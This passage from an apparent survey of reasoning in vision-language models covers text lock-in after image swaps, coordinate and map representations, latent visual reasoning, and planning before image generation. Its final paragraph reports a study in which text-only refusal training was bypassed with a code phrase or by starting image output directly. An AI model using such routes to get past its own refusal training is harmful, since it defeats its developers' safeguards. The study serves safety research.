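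The first three re-grounded, meaning they followed the new picture when it contradicted their own text. The other three kept following the text, much like the open-weight models. The balanced set is the better test for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, because neither used the hard pictures much even when answering directly.

Hidden reasoning could explain the split, because the three models that locked in were the ones Zhang ran with reasoning turned off. Claude Opus 5.5 used hidden reasoning every time it answered about a swapped picture. GPT-6 Astra did so on 145 of 150 hard questions. On the five pairs of hard questions where GPT-6 Astra used no reasoning tokens, it gave the same answer for both pictures.

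GPT-6 Astra's results are also some evidence against this explanation. On the balanced set, it used no reasoning tokens for 59 pairs, and its answers matched the picture in all of them. But the model controls when it skips reasoning, so these may have been the easiest pairs. There are no reported figures for how much Gemini 4 Argon reasons. Running Qwen3.8-Max on the same swaps with reasoning turned on would be a much better test than comparing different companies' models.

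### Noticing a change and repairing a mistake

In the swap test, the text is usually true of the first picture and false of the second. A model can pass by detecting that the second picture doesn't match the text it wrote. Correcting its own mistake is harder, because the model may misread the picture the same way when it processes it again.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed the swap test without showing that it could repair its mistakes. On the 133 hard questions where its text was true of the first picture, the image effect was 90.2 points. On the 17 where its text was false, the effect was −52.9. The effect would be positive if the model repaired its mistakes and zero if it just repeated its text.

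Suppose the square is in front, but Claude writes that the circle is. When Zhang swaps the picture, the circle is in front, so the sentence becomes true. The negative score means that Claude often abandoned its sentence after the swap and answered as if the square were in front. It apparently looked at both pictures and misread both. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only 17 questions, but there is no sign that Claude was correcting the false relations it had written.

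The same caution applies to Shi and colleagues' finding that models recovered when a user asked them to check again. The models could already answer most questions about the new picture when it was shown alone, so the test didn't show whether checking again would help with a picture that the model had misread the first time.

### Attempts to restore the image's influence

Zhang tried several methods that don't require knowing the right answer. One monitored the probability of the model's own direct answer and rewrote any sentence that pushed it below 0.5. Where CoT had caused significant losses, this recovered 9.8 to 21.8 points, but it never significantly beat direct answering. It also discarded at least 59% of the corrections CoT had made and used 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens.

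Taking the answer straight from the written relation avoids errors at the third stage. On the balanced set, this method was 4.0 points more accurate than direct answering. On depth questions about photographs, it was 5.4 points less accurate, because the written relations were often false. Telling the models to look carefully before reasoning also lowered accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues added "Let me check this condition against the image" after their false sentence, which raised recovery on everyday scenes by 2 to 15 points, depending on the model. But it also made some models doubt true statements, especially on charts and mathematics. Adding images to the reasoning may not be enough either. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that models that mix images with text largely ignore the visual evidence.

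Fan and colleagues had more success by preventing the models from using their old text while they reasoned about the new picture. In five Qwen models, the share of answers that were right for the new picture rose from 35.3% to 53.6%, while the share that repeated the old answer fell from 39.2% to 3.7%. More than 40% of responses then gave neither answer. Just telling the models to start again produced no reliable gain.

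Training looks more promising. In a pilot, Zhang gave Qwen3-VL-8B its own texts, without their conclusions, and trained it to give the answer that the picture showed. All 5,040 training examples used computer-drawn scenes. One version paired each text with the picture it described, so the two disagreed only when the model had made a mistake, which happened in 13.3% of examples. The other version used the opposite picture for half of the examples.

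| Image effect with original text fixed | Before training | Own pictures | Half opposite pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored photographs | 1.3 | 90.7 | 93.4 |
| Photographs of objects pasted to overlap | 2.9 | 51.7 | 58.9 |

So the picture regained much of its influence in tests on photographs, though the model had trained only on drawings. The opposite pictures added little, and they taught the model to distrust the text even when the image gave no evidence against it. When Zhang replaced the mirrored photographs with plain grey images, leaving the text as the only evidence, the version trained on its own pictures still followed the text 95.9% of the time, while the version trained with the opposite pictures did so only 57.1% of the time.

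The training also made the model change some correct answers. This was measured on questions from other benchmarks that the model had answered correctly both directly and with CoT. When given its earlier text, the model kept 98.9% of its correct answers before training. After training, the version trained on its own pictures kept 96.2%, and the other version kept 92.8%.

Lyu and colleagues got similar results when they trained two other models on examples of checking a false sentence against the picture and correcting it. Recovery rose from 61.1% to 88.4% in InternVL3.5-8B and from 70.3% to 85.2% in MiMo-VL-7B. Recovery also improved when the false sentence began with "Looking at the image", which hadn't appeared in the training.

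In Zhang's pilot, the 3-point loss from CoT on the wider pool disappeared in both versions. But CoT was still no better than direct answering, even on the balanced set, where the two differed by at most 0.1 points.

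## Which intermediate steps help with space: prose, coordinates, maps or pictures?

In the experiments on overlapping shapes, models reduced a picture to one sentence, and when that sentence was false, the answer usually matched it. Instead of describing a spatial step in prose, a model can list coordinates, draw a map out of characters, mark up the picture, generate a new one, or represent the step in numerical states without text.

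### One route in several forms

In this map, S is the start, G is the goal, dots are free cells and # marks a wall. The numbers label the columns and rows.

```
    1 2 3 4 5
1   S . # # #
2   # . . . #
3   # . # # #
4   # . . . .
5   # # # # G
```

The shortest route takes eight moves: right once, down three times, right three times and down once. In prose, a model might write "go right, head down the corridor, take the opening on the right and go down to the goal". But the corridor has two openings on the right, in rows 2 and 4, and the one in row 2 is a dead end. The sentence doesn't specify which one to take, so a model that continues from it has to work out its position again. "Turn right" would be worse, because someone walking down the map who turns right faces the left edge.

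A coordinate list records the position after each move. With the column written first, the route is (1,1), (2,1), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4), (3,4), (4,4), (5,4), (5,5). Each move changes one number by 1, so a model at (2,4) that moves right is at (3,4). Coordinates suit this task because the positions are discrete, with none between (2,4) and (3,4), so they can be recorded exactly, whereas any description of a face or the angle of a cup handle leaves something out.

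A model can find the route by listing every cell it can reach in one move, then in two, and so on, a method called breadth-first search. After four moves, the newly reached cells are (2,4) and (4,2). The cell (4,2) leads nowhere new, so the search continues from (2,4) alone. Writing the lists down helps because they stay in the model's input.

| Form | What the model produces | What it keeps | What it can lose |
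|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Take the opening on the right" | Directions, rules, reasons | Exact position |
| Coordinates or code | (2,4), then (3,4) | Exact position and distance | Walls, unless it lists them too |
| Text grid | The whole map, redrawn | Position and surroundings | Anything smaller than a cell |
| Sketch | A mark that software adds to the picture | The original picture | Whatever the model doesn't mark |
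| Generated image | A new picture showing the route | Layout and appearance | Details that the generator changes |
| Latent reasoning | Numerical states | Possibly fine visual detail | A readable record |

### Redrawing the map after each move

*Mind's Eye of LLMs* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Visualization-of-Thought, a prompting method that tells a model to "visualize the state after each reasoning step". GPT-4 then redrew a text grid as it worked. On 496 maps, it reached the destination 14.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% when told only to think step by step. A version of GPT-4 that saw the map as a picture succeeded 5.6% of the time. Redrawing also raised accuracy from 54.2% to 63.9% on puzzles about fitting shapes into a rectangle.

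These figures compare redrawing with ordinary chain of thought, so they don't measure the gain over direct answering. Only 26.5% of GPT-4's final navigation maps and 24.3% of its final puzzle grids were accurate. When the drawing was accurate, GPT-4 gave the right answer in 65% of navigation cases and 77% of puzzle cases.

Drawing is unnecessary when a simpler notation can record the whole state. In another test, GPT-4 moved around a ring of 12 places. It could convert "15 steps clockwise, then 3 back" into (15 − 3) mod 12 = 0, which is the starting place. Ordinary chain of thought scored 52.5% and redrawing scored 49.5%. Redrawing didn't improve the score, though the gap of six questions out of 200 is too small to show that it did harm.

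Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, distinguished how much a map helps from how well the model can draw one. The models read a description of up to eight objects and said how two of them were related. They answered from the description alone, after drawing their own map, or with a correct map beside the description.

| | Description only | Own map first | Correct map supplied |
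|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.3% | 91.9% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 83.8% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.8% | 82.3% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0% | 66.6% | 83.7% |

So a map helped these models only when someone else drew it. A text grid is hard to draw because the model writes it row by row, and every object has to fit all the stated relations at once. GPT-4.1's maps showed only about half of the described relations correctly, but it still answered 83.8% of the questions correctly, so it can't have taken most of its answers from its own map.

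A map can still serve as a check on an answer, even when the correct answer isn't known. When Qwen3-235B answered first and then drew a map, 84.2% of all its answers were right, compared with 95.0% of those that agreed with the map.

Learning to draw maps was more useful than drawing them during the test. After training on 4,000 examples of turning descriptions into maps, Qwen3-30B scored 82.2% from the description alone, up from 75.0%. When the trained model drew a map first, it scored 79.1%. After training on the reverse task, describing finished maps, accuracy was 73.7%. Both kinds of training used the same layouts, so seeing more layouts doesn't explain the improvement.

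### When a program places the objects

Software can take over the step that models do badly. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2026) uses StepGame, a set of short stories with statements such as "X is to the left of W". The model has to work out how two objects are related, which may require combining up to ten statements.

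A model rewrote each story as a list of relations, such as {X, left, W}, which was the most basic structured version. A program turned these relations into the other versions, coordinates or a grid. The model then answered from one version at a time.

| | Original story | List of relations | Coordinates | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7% | 42.1% | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.0% | 60.6% | 75.6% | 84.6% |
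| GPT-5.1 | 74.3% | 64.5% | 87.0% | 87.8% |

The list of relations is as structured as the coordinates, yet it lowered accuracy for all three models. With the list, the model still has to combine the relations, while the coordinates and the grid already contain the result. If X is at (0,0), W at (1,0) and O at (2,0), the model only has to compare two numbers to see that X is to the left of O. The large gains therefore come mainly from the program combining the relations, and they don't show that a model would do as well if it wrote its own coordinates.

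Whether the grid helped also depended on how many statements the model had to combine. When one statement was enough, GPT-5.1 scored 99% from the story and 92% from the full grid, because mistakes in extracting the relations carried over into the grid. With ten statements to combine, it scored 58% from the story and 83% from the grid.

A method that explores several lines of reasoning in words raised GPT-5.1's overall score from 74.3% to 86.0%, almost as high as with the grid. Extra computation therefore helped this model nearly as much as the change of form did. Qwen3-32B gained only 1 point from the same method.

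The grid helped less on SpaRTUN, a benchmark whose stories include more complicated relations, such as one object touching another from the inside. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 55.8% with the story to 60.2% with the full grid, and Qwen3-32B gained up to 8%, but GPT-5.1 fell from 70.0% to 67.6%. The models extracted relations less accurately here than on StepGame, and the program then placed objects based on those errors. Removing objects irrelevant to the question raised GPT-5.1's grid score to 71.7%.

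The way coordinates are written can also affect performance. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) compared several notations for the same coordinates and found that sets and near-prose formats generally worked better than one resembling pseudo-code. Qwen models were an exception and did much better with a dictionary format.

### Maps of real rooms

Each object in a maze has an exact cell, but in a room someone has to judge where things are before writing their coordinates, and putting that judgement into numbers doesn't make it more accurate. Written descriptions of spatial relations had the same problem on depth questions about photographs.

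Coordinates allow exact calculation if the positions are right. In an example from *Map2Thought* (2026), a trash bin is at [5, 13] and a nightstand is at [14, 11]. They are 9 cells apart in one direction and 2 in the other, so the distance is √(9² + 2²), or about 9.2 cells. A prose description such as "the nightstand is across the room from the bin" doesn't contain enough information to calculate this distance.

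Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, tested whether models could make such maps from video. Their benchmark, VSI-Bench, has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor scenes. Asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to think step by step lowered its average score by about 4%, and its scores on questions about room and object size by 8% to 21%. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also found that chain of thought didn't help small and medium versions of Qwen2-VL on this benchmark.

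But drawing a map seemed to help with one type of question, about which of several objects is closest to another. Gemini wrote each object's position on a 10 × 10 grid, then answered from this "cognitive map".

| | No map | Own map | Correct map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid | 46% | 56% | 66% |
| 20 × 20 grid | 46% | 54% | 78% |

A finer grid made the correct map more useful, since it rounds positions less, but it didn't help when Gemini had to fill in the positions. In Gemini's maps, 64% of the shortest distances between objects were right to within one cell, but none of the longest distances were right.

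The gain of 10 points may amount to only five questions. All these scores are even percentages, as they would be if the models were tested on the benchmark's reduced set of 50 questions per task. Results for other models were mixed. LLaVA-Video-72B rose from 36% to 42% with its own map, while the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 40% to 32%. The experiment doesn't show that maps help on VSI-Bench as a whole, because Yang and colleagues tested them only on relative distance.

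In *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested maps with and without training. Their MindCube benchmark gives a model a few photographs of a scene and questions about objects that may be out of view. Random guessing scores about 32%. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,050 questions.

| Training | What the model writes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
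| None | Answer only | 37.8% |
| None | Prose reasoning, then answer | 40.5% |
| None | Map and prose reasoning, then answer | 41.3% |
| On examples | Answer only | 52.7% |
| On examples | Prose reasoning, then answer | 55.4% |
| On examples | Map, then answer | 54.3% |
| On examples | Map and prose reasoning, then answer | 57.8% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | Prose reasoning, then answer | 59.1% |
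| Examples, then reinforcement learning | Map and prose reasoning, then answer | 61.3% |

Training on bare answers, with no map or reasoning, accounts for 14.9 of the 23.5 points in the rise from 37.8% to 61.3% that Wang and colleagues emphasise. Adding a map to prose reasoning gained 2.4 points after training on examples and 2.2 after reinforcement learning, differences small enough that they could be chance.

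A second set of runs, in which the training maps always listed objects in the same order, gave clearer support for maps. The model scored 60.8% with a map and reasoning, compared with 53.5% with reasoning alone. But the fixed order gave the model a more predictable pattern to learn, so Wang and colleagues prefer the results with the order shuffled. The prose-only version contains no map, so the 1.9-point difference in its score between the two sets of runs gives a rough idea of how much such results vary.

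The untrained model scored only 32.0% when it answered directly from a correct map, but 41.4% when it reasoned over the same map first. It apparently couldn't read the map well enough to answer in one step. According to the list of test conditions, the model had the map instead of the photographs, so the 32.0% doesn't show that adding a map does harm.

### Planning a long route in words

Writing out the steps can help more with a maze than with most perceptual questions, because every move depends on the one before. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path as an exact list of moves. The table shows how many of 100 mazes two models solved at each level of reasoning effort.

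| | No reasoning | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |

These gains from writing are among the largest on any visual task. The models generally converted the picture into a text grid, then searched it step by step, much like the breadth-first search in the route example. They did this even when the prompt told them not to build a grid or search it. Chain of thought here includes structured notation, so the result doesn't show that ordinary prose is enough.

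Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved all eight mazes that had few or no walls, but only two of the 15 in which walls filled a quarter of the available cells. With low reasoning effort, it solved all 15. So it could get the information it needed from the pictures but couldn't plan a route in a single step.

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% of the mazes from images and 90% when it received the correct text grid. The change in form helped, even though the mazes and goals stayed the same, because the model no longer had to work out which cells were walls.

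Searching in words can also take many tokens. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 solved only four of ten 20 × 20 mazes and reached its token limit on others. High accuracy does show that a model can solve a spatial problem by turning it into one that suits text. Rodríguez Salgado concludes that it doesn't show humanlike spatial understanding, which seems right.

Saved intermediate results can help in larger environments too. *Thinking on Maps* (2025) found that models exploring a map did better with a stored sequence of the places they had visited than with an ordinary dialogue record. The sequence keeps the visits together in order, while the dialogue record mixes them with other text.

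### Sketches and generated images

A sketching tool lets a model add to a picture without redrawing the rest. The model might ask software to zoom in, highlight a route or draw a line, and then look at the result. *See2Think* (2026) scores whether the requested mark is relevant, whether the software draws it correctly, and whether the model uses it afterwards. In one successful example, GPT-5.5 highlighted the parallel branches of a circuit before working out the resistance.

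*MentalThink* (2026) has a model write its drawings as SVG, a text format that describes shapes with code. SVG lies between coordinates and a sketch because the model can move a circle by editing a number, and software can turn the code into a picture.

An image generator redraws the whole picture, so when it adds a path to a maze, it may also move a wall. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) instructs a model to draw a continuous red path from start to goal while leaving the original maze unchanged.

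The largest comparison of this method found that generated images usually lowered accuracy. Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, had a VLM describe an image that would help, sent the description to an image generator, and had the VLM answer using both the original and generated images. They tested 13 combinations of VLM and generator on ten tasks. Accuracy fell in 106 of the 130 results, by 3.7 points on average.

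Losses were largest on questions about small objects in detailed photographs, averaging 21.0 points. To test whether the image itself was responsible, Yu and colleagues kept the written description the same and changed only what came with it. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 60.2% with the description alone, 58.6% with a second copy of the original photograph, and 49.7% with a generated image, so the harm came from what the generated image showed.

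Cropping the original photograph worked better than generating a close-up. On 43 questions where the model had asked to zoom in, it scored 72.1% with a real crop and 51.2% with a generated image. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 5 to 37 points. Still, there is a clear reason for crops to work better, because they keep the original pixels, while a generator can change the objects, for example by replacing a small blue stool with a large white one.

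In a sample of wrong answers, however, 66% came from a poor description of the image to draw, 28% from a faulty image and 6% from a mistake in the final answer. A better image generator would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Accuracy improved consistently on only one task, judging whether an object would fit in a given place, where it rose in 12 of the 13 combinations. Yu and colleagues suggest that drawing the object in that place helps because it shows exactly the scene the question is about. But much of the improvement may have come from writing the description or from answering in two stages. In their tests, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy rose from 45.7% to between 65.7% and 69.5%, with little difference among the four image generators. When the written description was held fixed, adding the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by only 1.9 points (interval −5.7 to 8.6).

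Models don't always make good use of a correct image. On a set of maze questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 44.7% with no added image, 40.0% with a generated one and 49.8% with a correct one. *MentisOculi* (2026) found no case in which generating images beat text-only reasoning, and found that models often failed to benefit even from correct images.

Training can make images much more useful. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025) replaced the text grids of Visualization-of-Thought with pictures generated between steps of text. *Visual Planning* (2025) removed the text too, so each plan was only a sequence of images. On three grid-navigation tasks, its average rate of exactly correct plans was 27% higher than that of a model trained to reason in text. This shows that words aren't necessary for planning, even on tasks where they work well. But both systems had trained on these kinds of grid, so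 we can't infer much about what an untrained model gains from drawing.

*SelfThinker* (2026) tested whether a model still needs to draw intermediate images after training. The model was trained on its own generated images that had passed a correctness check. On visual-search problems, it then scored 99.0% with the checked image and 98.9% with only the original picture. An earlier model, ThinkMorph-7B, had scored 45.9% and 39.7% respectively. A version of SelfThinker trained only on grid navigation scored 92.9% on the search problems, with or without the checked image.

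As with learning to draw text maps, nearly all the benefit remained when the model drew nothing during the test. The drawings seem to have helped as training material, so comparing the trained and untrained models would give the false impression that drawing during the test caused the improvement.

### Latent visual reasoning

Generating an image forces a model to specify every pixel, including many that don't matter. Latent visual reasoning, described in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026), avoids this. After a special marker, the model uses its final internal state as its next input instead of turning it into a token. It usually repeats this for a fixed number of steps before returning to text. These internal states are called latent tokens.

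In principle, reasoning in internal states could preserve visual detail that words lose, because a word is one choice from a fixed vocabulary, while an internal state contains thousands of numbers. Xie and Alanwar cite several tasks on which models that reason in latent states or images outperform models that use verbal chains of thought, but they note that such reasoning is harder to audit.

Better accuracy doesn't prove that the latent tokens contain useful pictures. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced them with uninformative dummy tokens, and accuracy stayed the same. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) removed the latent tokens but kept the markers around them, which preserved 78% to 100% of the gain in several tests. The markers may have changed how the model used the original image, or put the model into a format it had learned to associate with careful answers.

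*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that latent tokens changed only weakly when researchers changed an image so that the correct answer changed. This resembles text lock-in, except that nobody can read the tokens to see which object or position they represent. The proposed remedy trains the tokens to distinguish relevant visual evidence from mismatched evidence, and it improved results in models with up to 235 billion parameters.

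In at least one system, the latent tokens evidently do affect the answers. In *UniVLR* (2026), replacing them with zeros lowered one score on detailed images from 58.8 to 53.2, and repeating the first latent token in place of the others lowered another score from 78.8 to 73.0. Part of the loss, however, could come from giving the model inputs unlike those it had trained on.

Differences in training may explain the disagreement. According to *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, the intermediate images in most training sets add little to the original picture, so a model can learn to ignore them. When the researchers trained a model on problems where the latent tokens contained enough information to answer them, the model relied on those tokens.

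## Do verbal plans improve the pictures a model makes?

An image generator always works from words, since even a direct request contains a prompt. A model may also write more text before it draws, such as a plan or a fuller version of the prompt.

### How a plan reaches the picture

In the simplest arrangement, a language model writes the plan and software adds it to the prompt of a separate image generator. A text encoder turns the words into numbers, which guide the generator as it refines random noise into a picture. The encoder can lose part of the plan. In SDXL, a generator from 2023, it processes at most 77 tokens and drops the rest.

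A unified model is one network that reads and makes both text and images. *Visual-Aware CoT* (2025) describes how this works in BAGEL, the unified model researchers have tested most with verbal plans. One part of BAGEL handles understanding and another makes images, but both use the same sequence of tokens. BAGEL adds everything it produces to that sequence, so if it writes a plan first, the image-making part can use the plan directly.

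A plan can also be a layout. The model in *Lavida-O* (2025) lists the objects and a box for each one before it draws. To edit a picture, it first finds the regions that need to change.

### Working out what to draw

Some prompts require a calculation or a fact that the user doesn't state. In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested BAGEL on prompts such as a request for as many erasers as 3 − 2. Other prompts set out arbitrary rules, for example that A stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, then asked for the animal that A represents. These came in pairs with the same rules but different answers, and BAGEL had to get both right. The table shows its success rates on prompts with one to three steps.

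| | Arithmetic | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 7%, 6%, 4% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Reasoning in text first | 60%, 44%, 23% | 75%, 57%, 46% |

Without written reasoning, three other models also scored close to zero, and none averaged more than 5%.

Writing first also helped BAGEL use facts it had learned as text. Niu and colleagues trained its language side on profiles of invented characters, then asked for pictures of, say, a character's favourite fruit. BAGEL succeeded 10% of the time when it drew directly and 63% when it wrote first. When it had to draw the character that a list of attributes described, writing first raised its success rate only from 0% to 15%. *GIR-Bench* (2025) also found that models often have the knowledge a picture needs but fail to use it when they draw.

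Training can recover some of this benefit without the text. Niu and colleagues trained BAGEL on pictures it had made after reasoning, but left the reasoning out. Its score without reasoning on one-step arithmetic rose from 7% to 29%, still less than half its score with reasoning. Training only on the harder symbol puzzles taught it to draw the same object every time. When training moved from easy puzzles to harder ones, its scores without reasoning reached 64%, 46% and 27%.

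### What in the plan makes the difference?

Comparing pictures made with and without a plan doesn't show which part of the text helped. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, replaced only the plan and kept the generator, settings and random seeds the same. They used 215 prompts from the WISE benchmark, which describe things without naming them, such as a flower people often give on Mother's Day. A vision-language model scored each picture from 0 to 2 against the benchmark's description of the right answer.

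The table shows the change in score compared with no plan. T2I-R1 is an image generator trained by reinforcement learning to reason before making an image. In the last column, a language model, Qwen3-8B, writes plans for SDXL. Qwen3-8B also wrote the outside sentence, which names the subject and adds a few details.

| Text added | BAGEL | T2I-R1 | Qwen3-8B with SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler about photography | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
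| The system's own plan | +0.40 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| One outside sentence | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.30 |
| The benchmark's description | +0.64 | +0.76 | +0.41 |

A sentence of 30 to 40 words did about as well as a plan of 105 to 131 words, so length alone didn't help. The sentence's apparent lead on the last two systems disappeared when a second VLM scored the pictures. The benchmark's description had an unfair advantage because the VLM graded the pictures against that same text. Two human annotators rated BAGEL's pictures for 40 prompts and found practically no difference between those made from that description and those made from BAGEL's own plan.

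The gains came from pictures that would otherwise have shown the wrong thing. BAGEL's own plan added 0.61 points where the model scored 0 without a plan, but changed the score by −0.07 where it already scored 2, a difference that could easily be chance.

Xu and colleagues conclude that a plan helps by specifying what to draw, and that the rest of the text adds nothing. Their results on WISE fit this conclusion, but WISE scores only whether the picture shows the right subject, so a plan that improved the composition would do little to raise the score.

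The 77-token limit explains why SDXL gained least from its plans. Of the plans Qwen3-8B wrote, 93% were too long, and cutting them to fit left 272 of 286 pictures byte-for-byte identical. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B how long its plans could be, it wrote less than half as much and the gain rose from 0.18 to 0.28, which was still no better than the gain from the single sentence.

### Colours, counts and positions

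Planning should help less when the prompt already specifies exactly what to draw. On GenEval, a benchmark with prompts such as "a photo of two dogs", BAGEL's reasoning raised overall accuracy only from 88.0% to 90.4%. Accuracy on object positions rose from 84.8% to 91.4%, and accuracy on counting, the weakest skill, rose from 44.7% to 47.4%.

Xu and colleagues then tested which instructions in a plan affect the picture. They wrote 20 vague prompts, such as one for a photo of a kitchen windowsill, and put four specific instructions in the plan: an object's colour, a count, a left-right arrangement and something to leave out. They also tried putting the same sentences in the user's prompt. The table shows how often BAGEL's pictures matched the instructions.

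| | Not mentioned | In the plan | In the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 22% | 80% | 95% |
| Count | 18% | 35% | 43% |
| Left or right | 55% | 57% | 70% |
| Object absent | 83% | 70% | 73% |

Only the colour instructions worked reliably. Instructions worked slightly better in the prompt than in the plan, but moving them to the prompt didn't fix the other three kinds. BAGEL apparently has trouble drawing the right number or arrangement of objects wherever the instruction appears. So in some of its failures on the arithmetic task, it may have calculated correctly but drawn the wrong number of erasers.

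Writing that there is no cat in the scene seemed to make a cat more likely to appear. The drop from 83% to 70% could be chance, but there was a similar drop with SDXL.

Training a generator to reason didn't make it better at understanding its plans. When Xu and colleagues reworded a plan without changing its meaning, compliance on colour fell by 37 points for T2I-R1, the generator trained to reason, and by 10 points for BAGEL.

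### A bad plan or a bad drawing?

These results suggest a weak link between plan and picture, at least for arrangements described in prose. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Plan, Not the Decoder*, found a strong link in GoT-R1, a model trained to write a plan with coordinates. GoT-R1 writes a short phrase and the corners of a box for each object, then produces the picture as a series of image tokens. Because the plan contains numbers, software can check the plan against the prompt and the picture against the plan.

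Gonuguntla tested the 1-billion-parameter version on 300 prompts about spatial relations, using an object detector to locate objects in the pictures. The pictures showed the planned arrangement 94% of the time. But only about 80% of the plans that software could check had the arrangement the user asked for, so most of the mistakes were in the plans.

The plans also depended on the prompt's wording. GoT-R1 planned correctly for 98% of prompts that put one thing "on the left of" another, but only 55% of those that said "on the right of". Rewording a prompt without changing the scene, for example from "a cat on the left of a dog" to "a dog on the right of a cat", produced the same gap. The model tended to put whatever the prompt mentioned first at the top left.

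Changing the plan while keeping everything else the same confirmed that it controlled the picture.

| Plan | Pictures with the right arrangement |
|---|---|
| GoT-R1's own | 75.0% |
| Own plan with the two boxes swapped | 47.7% |
| Own plan with the boxes corrected and moved apart | 85.7% |
| New, correct plan with well-separated boxes | 88.3% |
| New, correct plan with boxes that overlap like GoT-R1's own | 78.0% |

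Correcting the boxes achieved most of the gain that came from replacing the whole plan. Most of the improvement came from fixing plans that had been wrong, though the boxes also needed some space between them. The length of the new plans made little difference.

When Gonuguntla swapped the boxes in a plan but left the description unchanged, the two contradicted each other, and some pictures contained duplicate objects or merged two objects, such as a man and a giraffe, into one. Someone who corrects a plan by hand therefore has to change both the description and the box coordinates.

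The choice of scoring method could have reversed the conclusion. When a VLM was asked whether one object was to the left of another, it gave higher scores after the boxes were swapped, although the pictures had got worse. Human raters agreed with the object detector on 81% of pictures and with the VLM on 57%. Gonuguntla had earlier reported that replacing GoT-R1's plans made its pictures worse, but now attributes that result partly to this kind of scoring and partly to replacement plans that contradicted themselves.

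The 7-billion-parameter version of GoT-R1 followed its plans about as closely as the smaller version (92%) but wrote better ones. When it used its own plans, 86.3% of its pictures had the right arrangement, and correcting the plans no longer helped significantly.

These experiments don't show that planning is better than drawing directly. Removing the plan lowered GoT-R1's score to 45.3%, but the model had learned in training to rely on plans, so without one it often left out the objects altogether.

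GoT-R1 could differ from BAGEL because its plans include coordinates or because it was trained to follow them. Coordinates specify a position exactly, as they did in the maze example, and Xu and colleagues predicted that their findings wouldn't apply to plans with coordinates. Testing the same generator on plans with and without coordinates, after equal training on each, would show which explanation is right.

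Checking the plan can't catch mistakes that the generator makes while drawing. The system in *Large Language Models are Universal Reasoners for Visual Generation* (2026) makes a rough draft, has a language model write down where the draft departs from the prompt, and uses both to guide the final picture. This works because the language model is more reliable at spotting such mismatches than at avoiding them.

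### Pictures that a model can draw but not describe

A plan can only contain what the model can put into words, and some of what a model has learned about pictures seems to be missing from its text. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT with GPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a list of requirements for each poster and graded the results, which the researchers checked by hand.

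The descriptions failed 45% of the requirements, and the drawings failed about 6%. For the second Harry Potter film, ChatGPT drew a nearly perfect poster, but its description put a wand in Harry's hand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape and Dobby. ChatGPT was told to put accuracy before completeness, yet about three quarters of the errors in its descriptions were wrong or invented details, not omissions.

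The 45% is probably too high. When ChatGPT invented a character or object in either a description or a drawing, its absence became one of the requirements. Only the descriptions contained such inventions, so they were almost certain to fail these requirements. But the descriptions also got smaller details wrong about five times as often as the drawings, and that comparison doesn't depend on the invented characters.

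Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how ChatGPT makes pictures, so Aerni and colleagues ran controlled experiments on two open-weight unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They trained each to draw 600 artificial faces from invented names, updating only its language model so that all the new knowledge had to be stored there. The models drew the correct eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories about three times as often as they chose them in multiple-choice questions about the same people, where they did barely better than guessing.

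The same thing happened when the models could generalise from what they had learned. Aerni and colleagues gave made-up names to shapes, colours, positions and background patterns, and trained the models on 80% of the combinations. Both models could then draw most of the combinations they had never seen. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but when asked what the made-up position words meant, it did worse than the 25% expected from guessing.

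The training taught the models to produce a picture from a name but never a description, which may explain why they couldn't describe what they had learned. Aerni and colleagues compare this to models that learn "A is B" but can't infer "B is A". They suggest that ChatGPT has a similar gap because websites often show a film's title next to its poster but rarely next to a detailed description of the poster.

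Niu and colleagues found a gap in the other direction. BAGEL had learned facts as text but couldn't draw them until it wrote them down. Together, the two studies suggest that planning in words should help with knowledge a model learned from text and may hurt with knowledge it learned from pictures. If ChatGPT described a poster first and drew from the description, the picture would probably include some of the same mistakes.

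The gap also matters for safety, because developers often filter or train against harmful content using text alone. Aerni and colleagues used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They taught Janus-Pro to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", then used only text to train it to refuse requests for feet. It refused 89% of requests that used ordinary words and 24% of those that used the code phrase. When the researchers skipped the written reply and started the image directly, the model could still draw feet.

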